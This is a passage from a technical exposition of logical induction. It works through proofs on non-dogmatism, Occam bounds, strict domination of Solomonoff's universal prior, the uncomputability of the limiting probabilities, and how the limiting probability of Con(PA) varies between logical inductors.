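A gain of $99 is still limited, so this trader doesn't exploit the market by itself. The last step is to combine infinitely many of these traders, with k = 2, 8, 24, 64 and so on. The jth has k = j × 2^j, and we divide all its orders by 2^j, so it risks at most 1/2^j dollars and can gain j dollars. The tenth, for instance, has k = 10,240 and risks less than a tenth of a cent for a possible gain of $10. Together the traders risk at most one dollar, since ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on adds up to 1, but their possible gains have no upper limit, even after we subtract up to a dollar for the losses of the others. The combined trader therefore exploits the market, so some ε must work.

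The proof would fail if the sentences on the list contradicted each other. A trader that held 50 shares in Con(PA) and 50 in its negation would have shares worth $50 under every assignment in play, never $100. The proof would also fail if no program could produce the list, because the trader has to know which sentences to buy. No program can list exactly the true sentences of arithmetic, so uniform non-dogmatism does not guarantee any weight for the true completion of PA. It does guarantee some weight for PA as a whole if the logical inductor starts from pure logic. The universal semimeasure, Solomonoff's prior for predicting sequences of bits, gives the completions of PA no weight.

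### How small can the probabilities get?

The number ε has to depend on the list, because some consistent theories must get very little weight. PA has infinitely many consistent extensions that exclude each other. We could add the negation of an independent sentence φ1, or add φ1 and the negation of a sentence φ2 that is independent of PA + φ1, and so on. The weights of these extensions add up to at most 1, so at most a hundred of them can have a weight of 1% or more.

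Garrabrant and colleagues show that how low a sentence's probability can be depends on how hard the sentence is to describe. They measure this difficulty by prefix complexity, written κ(φ). For a universal computer that reads its program one bit at a time, κ(φ) is the number of bits in the shortest string that makes the computer output φ, whatever bits come afterwards. A long sentence can have low complexity. The conjunction of the first million axioms of PA would fill many books, but a short program can print it. A sentence that records a thousand coin tosses with no pattern takes up only about a page, but usually no program much shorter than a thousand bits can print it.

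The Occam bounds then say how far from 0 and 1 the limit must stay. For each logical inductor there is a constant C > 0 such that, for every sentence φ,

- if Γ does not refute φ, then P∞(φ) ≥ C × 2^(−κ(φ));
- if Γ does not prove φ, then P∞(φ) ≤ 1 − C × 2^(−κ(φ)).

Suppose an independent sentence has a complexity of 20 bits and C is 1/100. Its limiting probability must then be at least C × 2^−20, or about 1 in 105 million, away from both 0 and 1. Each additional bit of complexity halves this margin. A program that prints Con(PA) has to include a definition of proof in PA, so it would probably need hundreds of bits or more. With 500 bits, the margin would be about C × 3 × 10^−151.

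The proof uses the same method as before, with a budget for each sentence. The trader for k buys up to k + 1 shares in every sentence φ, but only at prices below 2^(−κ(φ))/(k + 1), so it spends at most 2^(−κ(φ)) dollars on φ. Its total spending is at most a dollar, because a universal computer running a program of random coin tosses outputs φ with probability at least 2^(−κ(φ)), and these probabilities add up to at most 1 over all sentences. If no constant C worked, then for every k there would be an irrefutable sentence cheap enough for the trader to buy its full k + 1 shares. This trader would be at least k dollars ahead on some truth assignment in play, and we could combine the traders for different k as before.

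No program can compute κ(φ) exactly, because there is no general way to determine which shorter programs will eventually output φ. But the trader can run more and more programs and use the length of the shortest one found so far that outputs φ. This estimate is never too low, so at worst the trader waits for a lower price than necessary, and it buys once the estimate has improved enough.

The weak point of these bounds is the constant C, which the proof shows to exist without giving its value. It may be 1/100 or 10^−1000. It also depends on the choice of universal computer. If we switch to one whose programs are all 10 bits longer, every 2^(−κ(φ)) becomes 1,024 times smaller and C becomes 1,024 times larger. So for any single sentence, such as Con(PA), the bounds add nothing to what we already know from non-dogmatism. If C is small enough, they allow a limit of 0.999 or of 10^−200.

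The bounds are informative only when applied to infinitely many sentences at once, where they limit how fast the probabilities can shrink as the sentences get more complex. For instance, the limiting probability can't be 4^(−κ(φ)) for every irrefutable sentence φ. If C were 2^−30, a sentence of complexity 40 would need a probability of at least 2^−70, but 4^−40 is only 2^−80. With a smaller C, the same conflict would occur at a more complex sentence.

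The Occam bounds also don't rank sentences by simplicity, since they set only a minimum for the probability of a complex sentence. For example, the sentence "either PA is consistent or the thousand tosses came out exactly like this", with the patternless results written out in full, has a complexity of around a thousand bits or more. But it follows from Con(PA), so by coherence it is at least as probable as Con(PA). Similarly, the complexity of the conjunction of the first n axioms of ZFC grows without bound as n grows, because only finitely many sentences have programs below a given length. The Occam minimum therefore shrinks to 0, while uniform non-dogmatism keeps the actual probability above a fixed positive ε.

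### Doubt about truths

Whether a reasoner is non-dogmatic depends on what its theory proves, not on which sentences are true. A logical inductor over PA still doubts Con(PA) in the limit, even though Con(PA) is true.

Every universal sentence that PA leaves undecided is true. If a universal sentence "for every x, ψ(x)" is false, some number n is a counterexample, and PA can prove by computation that ψ(n) is false. PA therefore refutes the sentence, and its limiting probability is 0. So whenever a logical inductor over PA remains uncertain about a universal sentence in the limit, it is giving a true sentence a probability below 1. A Gaifman inductive reasoner would become certain of that sentence.

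It's hard to see how a logical inductor could do better with the information it has. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that if we number the basic sentences, their algorithm receives only a stream of messages from a theorem prover, such as "#8517 is false" or "#50105 and #68386 are true". The stream would be the same whether the sentences were meant to be about the ordinary natural numbers or about a nonstandard model where Con(PA) fails.

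Which sentences remain in doubt depends on the theory. ZFC proves Con(PA), so a logical inductor over ZFC becomes certain of Con(PA) in the limit. If ZFC is consistent, though, the inductor never becomes certain of Con(ZFC). PA together with the negation of Con(PA) is a consistent theory with a false axiom, and a logical inductor over it becomes certain in the limit that PA is inconsistent. This inductor still satisfies the definition of non-dogmatism, which allows certainty about any sentence the theory proves.

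## How does the limit compare with Solomonoff's universal prior?

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a general method for predicting the next bit of a binary sequence from the bits so far. It starts from a prior that gives some probability to everything a computer program could print. P∞ can also make these predictions, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the probability it gives to any finite sequence is at least a fixed positive fraction of the probability Solomonoff's prior gives. The reverse is false, because P∞ gives positive probability to the set of completions of PA and Solomonoff's prior gives that set probability zero.

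### A prior made of random programs

The universal semimeasure, M, gives each finite string x the probability M(x) that a certain computer's output starts with x when its input is a sequence of coin tosses. The computer reads input bits one at a time, prints output bits one at a time and never erases what it has printed. All the programs that work this way are numbered, and if the input starts with e 1s followed by a 0, the computer runs program e on the rest.

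Program 9, for example, runs when the tosses begin with nine 1s followed by a 0, which has a chance of 1 in 1,024. If program 9 ignores the rest of its input and prints 010101... for ever, then M gives at least 1/1024 to every beginning of that sequence, however long. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, trace the idea to Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits the observations and William of Occam's advice to prefer simple ones. M gives every program some chance, and programs that take fewer bits to specify get more.

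M falls slightly short of being a probability distribution. A program might print 0101 and then run for ever without printing another bit. Its chance counts towards M(0101) but not towards M(01010) or M(01011), so these two can add up to less than M(0101). A semimeasure is a function ν that allows for such losses. It gives the empty string probability 1, and for every string x,

ν(x) ≥ ν(x0) + ν(x1).

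Bienvenu and Porter (2014), in *Deep Π⁰₁ Classes*, compare a semimeasure to a flow that starts at the root of a tree, divides at each fork and may leak on the way down. A measure is the special case in which nothing leaks.

No program can compute M(x) exactly, but a program can approximate it from below. It runs more and more inputs for longer and longer, and whenever an output starts with x, it adds the chance of that input to its total. The total never falls, and it approaches M(x). But the program can't determine how much is still missing, because an input that has printed nothing so far may still print x.

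M is called universal because it dominates every semimeasure ρ that a program can approximate from below. That is, some constant c > 0, depending on ρ, satisfies M(x) ≥ c × ρ(x) for every string x. Leonid Levin and Alexander Zvonkin showed that every such ρ describes the output of some program fed coin tosses. If that program is number e, M runs it with probability 2^(−e−1), which can serve as c.

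### Reading predictions from P∞

To use a logical inductor as a predictor of bits, we add new symbols b1, b2, b3 and so on to the language, each standing for a statement that can be true or false. The theory Γ has no axioms about them. We read b1 as "the first bit is 1", and similarly for the others. The probability of a string is then the limiting probability of a conjunction. For example, P∞(01101) is the limiting probability of

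not b1, and b2, and b3, and not b4, and b5.

P∞ is coherent and exactly one of b6 and "not b6" is true, so P∞(011010) and P∞(011011) add up to exactly P∞(01101). Γ can't refute any of these conjunctions, so non-dogmatism makes all their probabilities positive. Once we have seen 01101, we can therefore compute the probability that the next bit is 1 as P∞(011011)/P∞(01101).

The deductive process never releases anything about the bits, and the inductor does not observe them. All the learning comes from this division. Like prediction with M, this is an idealisation, because it uses the limit rather than the prices on any actual day.

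### Domination, and the cost of a constant factor

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that P∞ dominates M. For each logical inductor there is a constant C > 0 such that, for every finite string σ,

P∞(σ) ≥ C × M(σ).

A constant factor sounds like a weak guarantee, since C might be 1/1000 or far smaller. But it applies once to the whole sequence, however long, and not once per prediction. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities that the predictor gave to each bit as it came. Suppose the bits are the output of program 9, so that M never gives the bits so far less than 1/1024, and suppose C is 1/1000. P∞ then never gives them less than 1/1,024,000. Each time the predictor gives the correct next bit a probability of 50% or less, the product at least halves. Twenty halvings would bring it down to 1/1,048,576, which is too low, so this can happen at most 19 times in the whole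 infinite sequence. The same calculation for other levels of confidence gives these limits:

| Probability given to the correct bit | Times this can happen with M | Times this can happen with P∞ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or less | 10 | 19 |
| 90% or less | 65 | 131 |
| 99% or less | 689 | 1,376 |

We can also bound the total probability that the predictor gives to the wrong bit over all predictions. If it gives the correct bit probability p, the wrong bit gets 1 − p, which is never more than −ln p. The total is therefore at most ln 1,024,000, or about 13.8. For M the corresponding bound is ln 1,024, or about 6.9, so the factor of 1,000 adds about 6.9 to the bound. Because the sum over infinitely many predictions is finite, the probability of the wrong bit must approach 0.

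Uniform non-dogmatism, from the previous section, gives part of this. A program can list the sentences "the first n bits match the output of program 9" for every n, so their probabilities all stay above some ε > 0. But each sequence could have its own, unrelated ε. Domination gives a single constant C for all sequences, so the bound for each depends only on how much weight M gives its program. The Occam bounds also have a single constant, but they are too weak here because the complexity of these sentences grows without bound as n grows.

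Domination also covers random sources, such as a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Solomonoff proved that M's total expected error is finite for every computable distribution, a theorem that *Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequences* (2020) restates. The proof needs only that M dominates the distribution, so it also works for P∞. If P∞ never falls below 1/1,024,000 of the true probability, the squared differences between the predicted and true chance of heads have an expected sum over all tosses of at most about 6.9, half the natural logarithm of 1,024,000. With probability 1, the predicted chance of heads therefore approaches 70%. *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Loef Random Sequences* (2007) points out for M that convergence can fail only on a set of sequences that has probability 0 under the true distribution. For example, the 70% coin could land heads forever,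 and a predictor would then become more and more sure of heads.

As with the Occam bounds, the proof of domination gives no value for C, so the size of an actual logical inductor's total error is unknown.

### The trader behind domination

The traders in the previous section held shares that could all pay out together. Here the sentences conflict (a sequence that starts with 0 doesn't start with 1), so a trader who buys shares in many strings can't count on all of them paying out. Garrabrant and colleagues solve this by using M to average over the possible sequences.

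The kth trader has one dollar and approximates M from below. For k = 99, the trader buys shares in a string σ when their price is less than 1/200 of the weight it has found for σ so far. If M chose the bits, a share in σ would pay M(σ) dollars on average, so every cent the trader spends would buy an average payout of at least $2.

If no constant C worked, some string would stay cheap enough for the trader to keep buying. The trader would buy until its holdings had an average payout of $100, spending at most 50 cents. At least one value in an average is as high as the average itself, so the holdings must pay at least $100 on some particular string of bits. Γ has no axioms about the bits, so the deductive process never rules that string out. The trader is therefore at least $99 ahead on a truth assignment that remains possible, and it never risked more than $1. Combining such traders for different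 k, as in the proof of uniform non-dogmatism, gives a trader that exploits the market.

### Strings that M cannot reach

Garrabrant and colleagues call the domination strict because M does not dominate P∞ in return. For every number C, there is a string σ with P∞(σ) > C × M(σ).

The proof uses separating strings, which are infinite strings of bits defined from a list of all programs, each run on the input 0. A string is separating if its ith bit is 1 whenever program i halts and outputs 1, and 0 whenever program i halts and outputs 0. If program i does something else or never halts, the ith bit can be either 0 or 1.

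No program can print a separating string. If one did, we could write another program that finds its own number i in the list, waits for the ith bit of the string, and outputs the opposite. The ith bit is supposed to match this program's output, so the string would not be separating.

P∞ nevertheless gives the separating strings positive probability. A program can run all the others in parallel and list the sentence b12 if program 12 outputs 1, "not b12" if it outputs 0, and so on for each program. The listed sentences can all be true together, so by uniform non-dogmatism there is some ε > 0 such that, for every n, the conjunction of the first n has probability at least ε. Since the distribution is countably additive, the set of all separating strings also has probability at least ε.

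M gives the separating strings no weight. To see why, consider M's total weight on the strings of length k that begin separating strings. This total can only fall as k grows. Suppose it approached 10% instead of 0. We could then print a separating string as follows.

For some large enough k, the total is at most 12%. A program can contain all the beginnings of length k, because there are finitely many, even if nobody knows which they are. To find the nth bit, the program looks at longer strings that extend these beginnings and reach the nth bit. It runs the approximation of M until it finds a weight of 8% on them. This search always ends, because the true weight is at least 10%. The program then prints whichever value of the nth bit has the larger share, which is at least 4%. If that value were wrong, none of this 4% could belong to beginnings of separating strings, so those beginnings would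 have at most 12% − 4% = 8%. But they have at least 10%, so the printed bit is never wrong. Since no program can print a separating string, the weight must approach 0.

The search depends on approximating M from below. Once the program has found a weight of 8%, later approximations can't lower it. But daily prices can go down as well as up, so the same search using P_n in place of M might stop at 8% on a day when the limiting weight is far lower.

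Strict domination follows from comparing the totals that M and P∞ assign. Suppose ε is 1% and n is large enough that M assigns the beginnings of length n a total of only one billionth. P∞ assigns the same strings a total of at least 1%, so for at least one of them P∞ must be at least ten million times as large as M. Increasing n makes this ratio arbitrarily large.

Rathmanner and Hutter suggest that Solomonoff's work arguably solves the problem of formalising optimal inductive inference. This claim needs qualifying because P∞ strictly dominates M, which is the best, up to a constant factor, only among semimeasures that a program can approximate from below. The qualification matters little for data from a computable source, because M's total expected error is already finite there and P∞ can reduce it by only a finite amount.

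### Completions of PA

We can write a completion of PA as a string of bits by listing all sentences of arithmetic and letting the ith bit be 1 if the completion contains the ith sentence. A program can list the conditions such a string must meet. Exactly one of each sentence and its negation has a 1, and the sentences in any finite set that PA refutes don't all have 1s. By uniform non-dogmatism, P∞ gives the set of these strings positive probability, just as it does the set of separating strings.

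If M also gave them positive weight, a computer fed with coin tosses would have a positive chance of printing a completion of PA. We could then turn the completion into a separating string by checking, for each i, whether it contains the sentence "program i outputs 1 on input 0". PA proves this sentence if the program outputs 1, and refutes it if the program outputs 0. Together, these two steps would print a separating string with positive probability, which we have just seen is impossible.

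Garrabrant and colleagues sketch their proof for separating strings and refer readers to Kučera and Nies (2011), *Demuth randomness and computational complexity*, for the full result. The result predates that paper. Bienvenu and Porter credit Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare with showing that no randomised program has a positive chance of producing a completion of PA.

Gödel's theorem is not enough to prove this, because it implies only that no program can print a completion, and random programs can do things that ordinary programs can't. The simplest example is tossing a coin forever, which with probability 1 produces a sequence that no program prints. Levin's *Forbidden Information* describes a theory that, like PA, has no completion whose axioms a program can list. Yet there is a list of pairs of axioms from which picking one of each pair at random gives a completion of the theory with probability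 99%. PA is harder to complete than this theory, because coin tosses don't help.

Bienvenu and Porter also prove that M's weight on the beginnings of separating strings falls, as the beginnings get longer, at a rate that a program can bound. Their argument, taken from Levin and Frank Stephan, uses programs whose outputs rule out strings that have too much weight. To push the weight below 1/8, we prepare 16 programs that all track the approximation of M. Whenever M's weight on strings that agree with all outputs so far reaches 1/8, one of the programs that has not yet given an output contradicts whichever prediction of its output has more weight among those strings. This rules out strings with a weight of at least 1/16. The total weight is at most 1, so this can happen at most 16 times, and 16 programs are enough. Thirty-two programs do the same for 1/16, and so on. The same kind of bound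 holds for completions of PA, so for any given randomised program, we can compute a length such that the program has less than a one-in-a-million chance of printing the beginning of a completion up to that length.

### Conditioning a computable prior on arithmetic

M dominates every computable probability distribution over bit strings, since a program can approximate such a distribution from below. If M gives a set of strings no weight, every computable distribution does too. M gives no weight to the completions of PA, so every computable prior gives them probability 0.

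A computable prior can't give positive probability to the set of strings that agree with every theorem of PA. It can give probability 1 to all the axioms, because a program can recognise an axiom of PA. But if it treated every other sentence as a coin toss, almost all the strings it produced would contradict some theorem.

This undermines a natural way to reason about arithmetic. We could start with M as a prior over the truth values of all sentences. Each day, we would remove the strings that conflict with newly proved theorems and rescale the rest. The probability of a sentence φ on day n would be the remaining weight of the strings where φ is true, divided by the total remaining weight. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that this total goes to 0, so the conditional probabilities may be ill-behaved.

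As an invented example, suppose the remaining strings where φ is true have a total weight of 0.2, and those where it is false also have 0.2, so φ has probability 50%. The next day's theorems remove nine tenths of the first group's weight, leaving 0.02 against 0.2, and the probability drops to 9%. The day after, new theorems remove nine tenths of the second group's weight, leaving 0.02 against 0.02, and the probability returns to 50%. If this pattern continues, the probability of φ swings between 9% and 50% forever, even though every step correctly conditions on true theorems.

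This can't happen if the total stays above some ε > 0. Each group's weight can only fall, so it approaches a limit, and the two limits add up to at least ε. The ratio of the weights therefore settles down. A prior with this property can't be computable, but it can be limit-computable, meaning that a program approaches it through guesses that may go up as well as down. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* proves that coherent limit-computable priors exist for arithmetic, and P∞ is such a prior when the logical inductor's theory is PA.

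## Can the limit be computed, and is it the same for every logical inductor?

P∞ is limit-computable because a program can compute the daily prices, which converge to it. But no program can compute P∞ to a requested accuracy, and the same is true of every coherent distribution over PA. The limit also differs from one logical inductor to another. All logical inductors over PA agree in the limit about sentences that PA proves or disproves, but we can build one that gives Con(PA) a limiting probability of 0.3 and another that gives it 0.999.

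### No program can say when a theorem's price has settled

A logical inductor's price for a sentence φ converges, so after some number of days it stays within a cent of its limit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can compute such a number of days for every sentence, even if the program only has to be right about theorems.

Suppose a function f takes a sentence φ and a margin ε and returns a day such that, if Γ proves φ, the price of φ is above 1 − ε on every later day. If Γ can represent every computable function, as PA can, then f is not computable.

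The proof shows that a computable f would let us decide whether Γ proves a sentence φ. We run two searches side by side. One looks for a proof of φ. The other looks for a whole number b and a day n after f(φ, 1/b) on which the price of φ is 1 − 1/b or less. If Γ proves φ, the proof search succeeds and the price search never does, because the price of a theorem stays above 1 − 1/b after day f(φ, 1/b). If Γ doesn't prove φ, the proof search never succeeds, but the limiting price is below 1 by non-dogmatism. Say it is 0.93. Then the price stays below 0.95 from some day on, so the price search succeeds with b = 20 once it reaches such a day after f(φ, 1/20). Exactly one search ends, and we learn whether φ is a theorem by seeing which one. No program can decide this for a consistent theory like PA, so f is not computable.

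The proof needs non-dogmatism. A procedure that always assigned probability 1 to every sentence, including false ones, would be right about every theorem from day 1, so the constant function f = 1 would work for it.

No program can compute the limiting price of every sentence, even to within 10 cents. A commenter on *Some criticisms of the logical induction paper* argues that if we could compute how long to wait for a given precision, we would get a computable set containing every provable sentence and no refutable one. Suppose a program could name, for each sentence, a day on which its price is within 10 cents of the limit. On that day, a theorem of PA would cost at least 90 cents and a refutable sentence at most 10, so the sentences that cost more than 50 cents on their named days would form such a set. We could then use this set to print a separating string, just as we could with a completion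 of PA, but no program can print one.

Computing P∞ over PA is exactly as hard as the halting problem, the problem of telling which programs stop. For each n, we can write a program that searches for a day after n on which the price of φ differs from P_n(φ) by more than a cent, and stops if it finds one. Given an oracle for the halting problem, we could ask about n = 1, 2, 3 and so on until it answered that the program runs forever. P_n(φ) would then be within a cent of the limit. Conversely, if we could look up P∞ to any accuracy, we could decide whether PA proves φ by searching for a proof while waiting for an approximation that shows P∞(φ) is below 1. Deciding provability would solve the halting problem, because PA proves "program i stops" exactly when program i stops.

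### No coherent distribution over PA is computable

Some other coherent distribution might be easier to compute than P∞. Mercier and colleagues looked for one, starting from two demands that the philosopher Hilary Putnam made of any formal theory of inductive reasoning. Its language should be rich enough to express scientific hypotheses, and its probabilities should be accessible. They take arithmetic as the minimum for the language and measure accessibility by levels of computability. The best case is a computable distribution. The second level consists of probabilities that a program can approach from below, always giving a lower bound such as "at least 0.4", or from above. The third level, called Δ2, consists of limit-computable probabilities. Mercier and colleagues show that the Gaifman condition rules out all these levels, so they drop it and require only coherence.

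A single completion of PA can be used to show that coherent distributions exist at level Δ2. No program can follow the standard recipe for a completion exactly, because that requires deciding which sentences have refutations. But a program can approximate the recipe by applying it on day n to the first n sentences and taking into account only refutations of at most n characters. Once its decisions about the earlier sentences have settled, its decision about the next one can change at most once, when a refutation turns up. Every decision therefore settles eventually, so the completion is limit-computable. Assigning probability 1 to every sentence in the completion and 0 to the rest gives a coherent distribution.

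Conditioning can't change these probabilities, since they are all 0 or 1. Mercier and colleagues therefore build several completions from different starting sentences and take a weighted average. With four completions of equal weight, a sentence that belongs to three of them has probability 0.75. This average is coherent and limit-computable, but it is dogmatic, because four completions can include at most four of PA's infinitely many mutually exclusive extensions, and all the others get probability 0. P∞ is also limit-computable, but it is non-dogmatic.

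To prove that no coherent distribution over PA is computable, suppose a program could compute every probability P(φ) to any desired accuracy. We could then use it to build a completion of PA, one sentence at a time. Suppose we have chosen nine sentences and their conjunction has positive probability, say 0.02. Adding φ10 to this conjunction and adding "not φ10" give two probabilities that sum to 0.02, so at least one is positive. We compute both with increasing accuracy until one is definitely above 0, for example when the program returns 0.007 with an error of at most 0.001. We choose that sentence and go on to φ11. If both probabilities are positive, we can choose either sentence. If one is exactly 0, we may never be able to confirm this, but we don't need to, because we will eventually confirm that the other is positive.

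The result is a computable path through the tree of sentences, and every finite conjunction of sentences along the path has positive probability. A coherent distribution gives probability 0 to any sentence PA refutes, so PA refutes none of these conjunctions. By compactness, the whole path is consistent with PA. It also settles every sentence, so it is a completion of PA. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no program can compute such a completion, so no program can compute P.

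This conclusion also follows from the previous section, because every computable prior gives the set of completions of PA probability 0 and a coherent distribution gives it probability 1. The fact about computable priors is stronger, since it also rules out a computable distribution with only 1% of its weight on completions. The path argument can't rule that out, because the path might follow the other 99%. But the path argument is much simpler and needs only Gödel's theorem.

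Approximating the probabilities from below is also impossible. A program that could do this for every sentence could do it for "not φ", and since P(φ) = 1 − P(not φ), it would also approximate P(φ) from above. The two approximations would converge, making P(φ) computable. This argument doesn't apply to Solomonoff's M, because the weights it gives to strings of a given length sum to less than 1, so lower bounds on the weights of the other strings don't yield upper bounds that converge to the weight of x.

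No coherent distribution over PA is at a lower level than P∞. But the levels are coarse, and a distribution concentrated on one completion of PA can still be easier to compute than P∞. Such a distribution gives probability 1 to many sentences that PA doesn't prove, so its values needn't reveal which sentences are theorems.

### Is a limit-computable prior any use?

Mercier and colleagues think limit-computability is not good enough. At no finite stage do we know how close the current guess is to the limit, or even whether it is too high or too low, and for finite reasoners "a miss here is as good as a mile". To the objection that statisticians also rely on results about infinitely large samples, they say that those results come with guarantees about how fast the error shrinks as the sample grows, and that sensible scientists trust them only when the rate is reasonable. The conditional probabilities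 we usually want have the same problem. Each is a ratio of two limit-computable numbers, so it is also limit-computable and also lacks such guarantees.

Their target is coherent priors in general, and they do not discuss logical induction. A defender of logical inductors can reply that the criterion also guarantees things about the daily beliefs, including good prices for theorems long before they are proved. This is an advantage over the guesses at a completion described above, whose only merit is their limit. But the commenter on *Some criticisms of the logical induction paper* anticipates this reply. The guarantees on daily beliefs also ensure only that a pattern will eventually hold, without specifying when.

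Another participant in that discussion answers that we can bound how many mistakes happen, but not when. We can work out such a bound for the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues. For example, the tenth trader on its list might always keep its losses below a dollar. The algorithm gives a copy of this trader the weight 2^−11, or 1/2,048. The combined trader gains less than one dollar in total, and the other copies together can't be down more than two dollars, so this copy's weighted gain is below three dollars. Without the weight, the trader gains less than $6,144. If it earns 10 cents from each mispricing of a certain kind, it can profit from fewer than 61,440 of them. The bound doubles with each place further down the list, and the mistakes may be spread over any length of time.

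The same participant explains why we can't require a day after which no trader can do well. On any day, there are computations the reasoner has not run. If it has no information about the last three digits of some output, it may price each of the 1,000 possibilities at a tenth of a cent. A trader whose program happens to contain the right digits can multiply its money by 1,000.

These replies seem to me to answer only part of the objection. They show that the daily beliefs are reasonable, but they don't show that any given price is a reliable estimate of its limit.

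### What the criterion leaves free

The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues construct involves arbitrary choices about the order in which it lists the traders, the weight each one gets, and the order in which MarketMaker tries out fractions. Kosoy (2017), in *A measure-theoretic generalization of logical induction*, shows that the proof works with any positive weights, as long as the weighted loss limits of all the copies of the traders have a finite sum.

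*Markets are Universal for Logical Induction* describes how logical inductors can still differ once every efficient trader is in the market. It shows that the prices of any logical inductor are also the prices of a market containing all the efficient traders, each with a limited budget, and one extra trader, M (not Solomonoff's prior, which is also written M).

The proof constructs M from the prices. Each day, M places the opposite of the other traders' combined order, selling every share they buy at the given prices, so it loses whatever they gain. If their combined gains never exceed $40, M needs a budget of a little over $40 to trade forever. If they could exploit the prices, M would eventually go broke and the construction would fail. Because there are infinitely many traders, their budgets must also be small enough to keep the combined gains finite. One way is to scale down the kth trader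 so that it can never gain more than 2^−k dollars.

The result shows that every logical inductor has the same prices as some such market, and that logical inductors differ only in the budgets and in the behaviour of M. A logical inductor needn't work by simulating the market.

The speed limit on traders doesn't affect which limiting beliefs are possible. Suppose we define a stronger kind of logical inductor that no exponential-time trader can exploit. Every logical inductor of this kind is also an ordinary one, since every polynomial-time trader also runs within exponential time. We can also turn an ordinary logical inductor into one of the stronger kind by keeping only its prices for days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, where the nth number is 2^(2^n), and sampling the deductive process on the same days. On day 2^(2^n), the ordinary speed limit allows more than enough time to run a trader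 that needs exponential time in n. If such a trader could exploit the selected prices, an ordinary trader could exploit the full sequence by trading only on those days. Skipping days doesn't change what a sequence converges to, so the two kinds of logical inductor over a theory have the same set of possible limits.

### Choosing the probability of Con(PA)

We can add a trader, V, to give Con(PA) a limiting probability of exactly 0.3. When the price of Con(PA) is p, V orders 0.3 − p shares. For example, it buys a tenth of a share at 20 cents and sells a fifth at 50 cents. We add V to the combined trader in the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues and let MarketMaker set prices against the new combination.

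V's daily gain is (0.3 − p)(1 − p) dollars if Con(PA) is true and −(0.3 − p)p if it is false. If we average these with weights 0.3 and 0.7, we get

0.3·(0.3 − p)(1 − p) − 0.7·(0.3 − p)p = (0.3 − p)².

MarketMaker keeps the combined gains of V and all the other traders below one dollar, and the others can't be down more than two dollars. V's total gain is therefore below three dollars under every truth assignment in play. Because Con(PA) is independent, some of these assignments always make it true and others make it false. Both of V's possible totals are below three dollars, so their weighted average, which is the sum of (0.3 − p)² over all days, never reaches 3. The price can therefore be 10 cents or more away from 30 cents on fewer than 300 days, and it converges to 30 cents.

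The result is still a logical inductor. The weighted average of V's two possible totals is never negative, and neither total reaches three dollars, so V can't lose more than seven dollars. The other traders' combined gains are therefore below eight dollars, and no efficient trader exploits the prices.

The same construction works for any fraction strictly between 0 and 1, including 0.999 and 10^−200. It also works for any finite list of sentences at once. For any coherent distribution over the completions of a theory and any margin of error, some logical inductor over the theory has limiting probabilities within that margin of the distribution's probabilities for every sentence on the list. The limits are therefore dense among coherent distributions under pointwise convergence.

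Matching finitely many sentences is a much weaker requirement than matching the whole distribution. Suppose some P∞ gave a single completion W a weight of 0.01. The probability of longer and longer conjunctions of sentences from W would fall towards 0.01, so some conjunction A would have a probability below 0.02. More than half of A's weight would then belong to W. A sentence φ would therefore be in W exactly when the price of "A and φ" ends up higher than the price of "A and not φ", which would make W limit-computable. But PA has uncountably many completions, and only countably many of them are limit-computable. If a distribution puts all its weight on a completion that is not limit-computable, every logical inductor gives that completion weight 0.

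The true completion of PA is one of these others, because Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic defines arithmetical truth. Every true sentence has a positive limiting probability, but the probability that they all hold is 0.

### Mixtures of logical inductors

*The set of logical inductors is not convex* answers a question from Sam Eisenstat by giving two logical inductors over the same theory whose average is not a logical inductor. By contrast, the average of two coherent probability assignments is always coherent.

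It uses sentences about a logical inductor's own prices. For a given logical inductor over PA, let φn be the sentence "this inductor's price for φn on day n is below 50 cents". A trader could profit if these prices were repeatedly well above or below 50 cents, so the price of φn on day n approaches 50 cents as n grows. We then build a second logical inductor that also resists slower traders, including ones with enough time to compute the first inductor's prices. Those traders can work out whether φn is true, so as n grows, the second inductor's price for φn on day n gets close to a dollar when φn is true and close to zero when it is false.

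The average of the two prices is close to 75 cents when φn is true and close to 25 cents when it is false. A trader can buy a share when the average is near 75 cents and sell one when it is near 25, wait until PA proves or disproves φn, and repeat. The trader makes about 25 cents each time at limited risk, so the average is not a logical inductor.

This counterexample concerns only daily prices. PA proves or disproves each φn, so both inductors agree about all of them in the limit. A simpler counting argument applies to the limits themselves. Every logical inductor is computable and there are countably many programs, so there are only countably many limits. But if two limits give Con(PA) probabilities of 0.3 and 0.6, their mixtures give it every real number in between, which is uncountably many. Most of these mixtures therefore can't be the limit of any logical inductor. Counting doesn't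 settle whether a mixture with simple weights, such as half and half, must be the limit of one.

### Is there a right probability for an independent sentence?

Two logical inductors over PA can be equally safe from exploitation and still give Con(PA) different limiting probabilities, such as 0.3 and 0.999. A limiting probability of 0.3 therefore reflects the traders and budgets of the inductor that assigns it, not the degree to which the evidence supports Con(PA).

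Some comparisons between limiting probabilities hold for every logical inductor. PA proves that if ZFC is consistent then PA is too, so Con(ZFC) can't have a higher limiting probability than Con(PA). If ZFC is in fact consistent, the limiting probability of Con(ZFC) must be strictly lower, because PA can't refute the sentence "PA is consistent and ZFC is not", and by non-dogmatism this sentence has positive probability. The logical induction criterion doesn't determine how large the difference is.

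Giving simpler traders more weight, as Solomonoff's prior does with programs, might single out a natural logical inductor. A participant in the discussion of *Some criticisms of the logical induction paper* suggested giving each trader a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length of its program. This length depends on the choice of universal computer. For Solomonoff's prior, changing the computer changes the probabilities by at most a constant factor, but the participant did not know whether different computers would produce similar logical inductors.

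*Universal inductors* asks a related question about logical inductors that assign probabilities to infinite bit strings, with no theory to constrain them. Must the limits of any two such inductors dominate each other up to a constant factor? The post leaves this open and notes that it is equivalent to the same question for logical inductors over a shared theory. A positive answer would still allow two inductors to give Con(PA) limiting probabilities of 0.3 and 10^−200, since these differ by a constant factor, but it would mean that all logical inductors over a theory give weight 0 to exactly the same sets of completions.

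## What is Gaifman inductivity, and which probability distributions have it?

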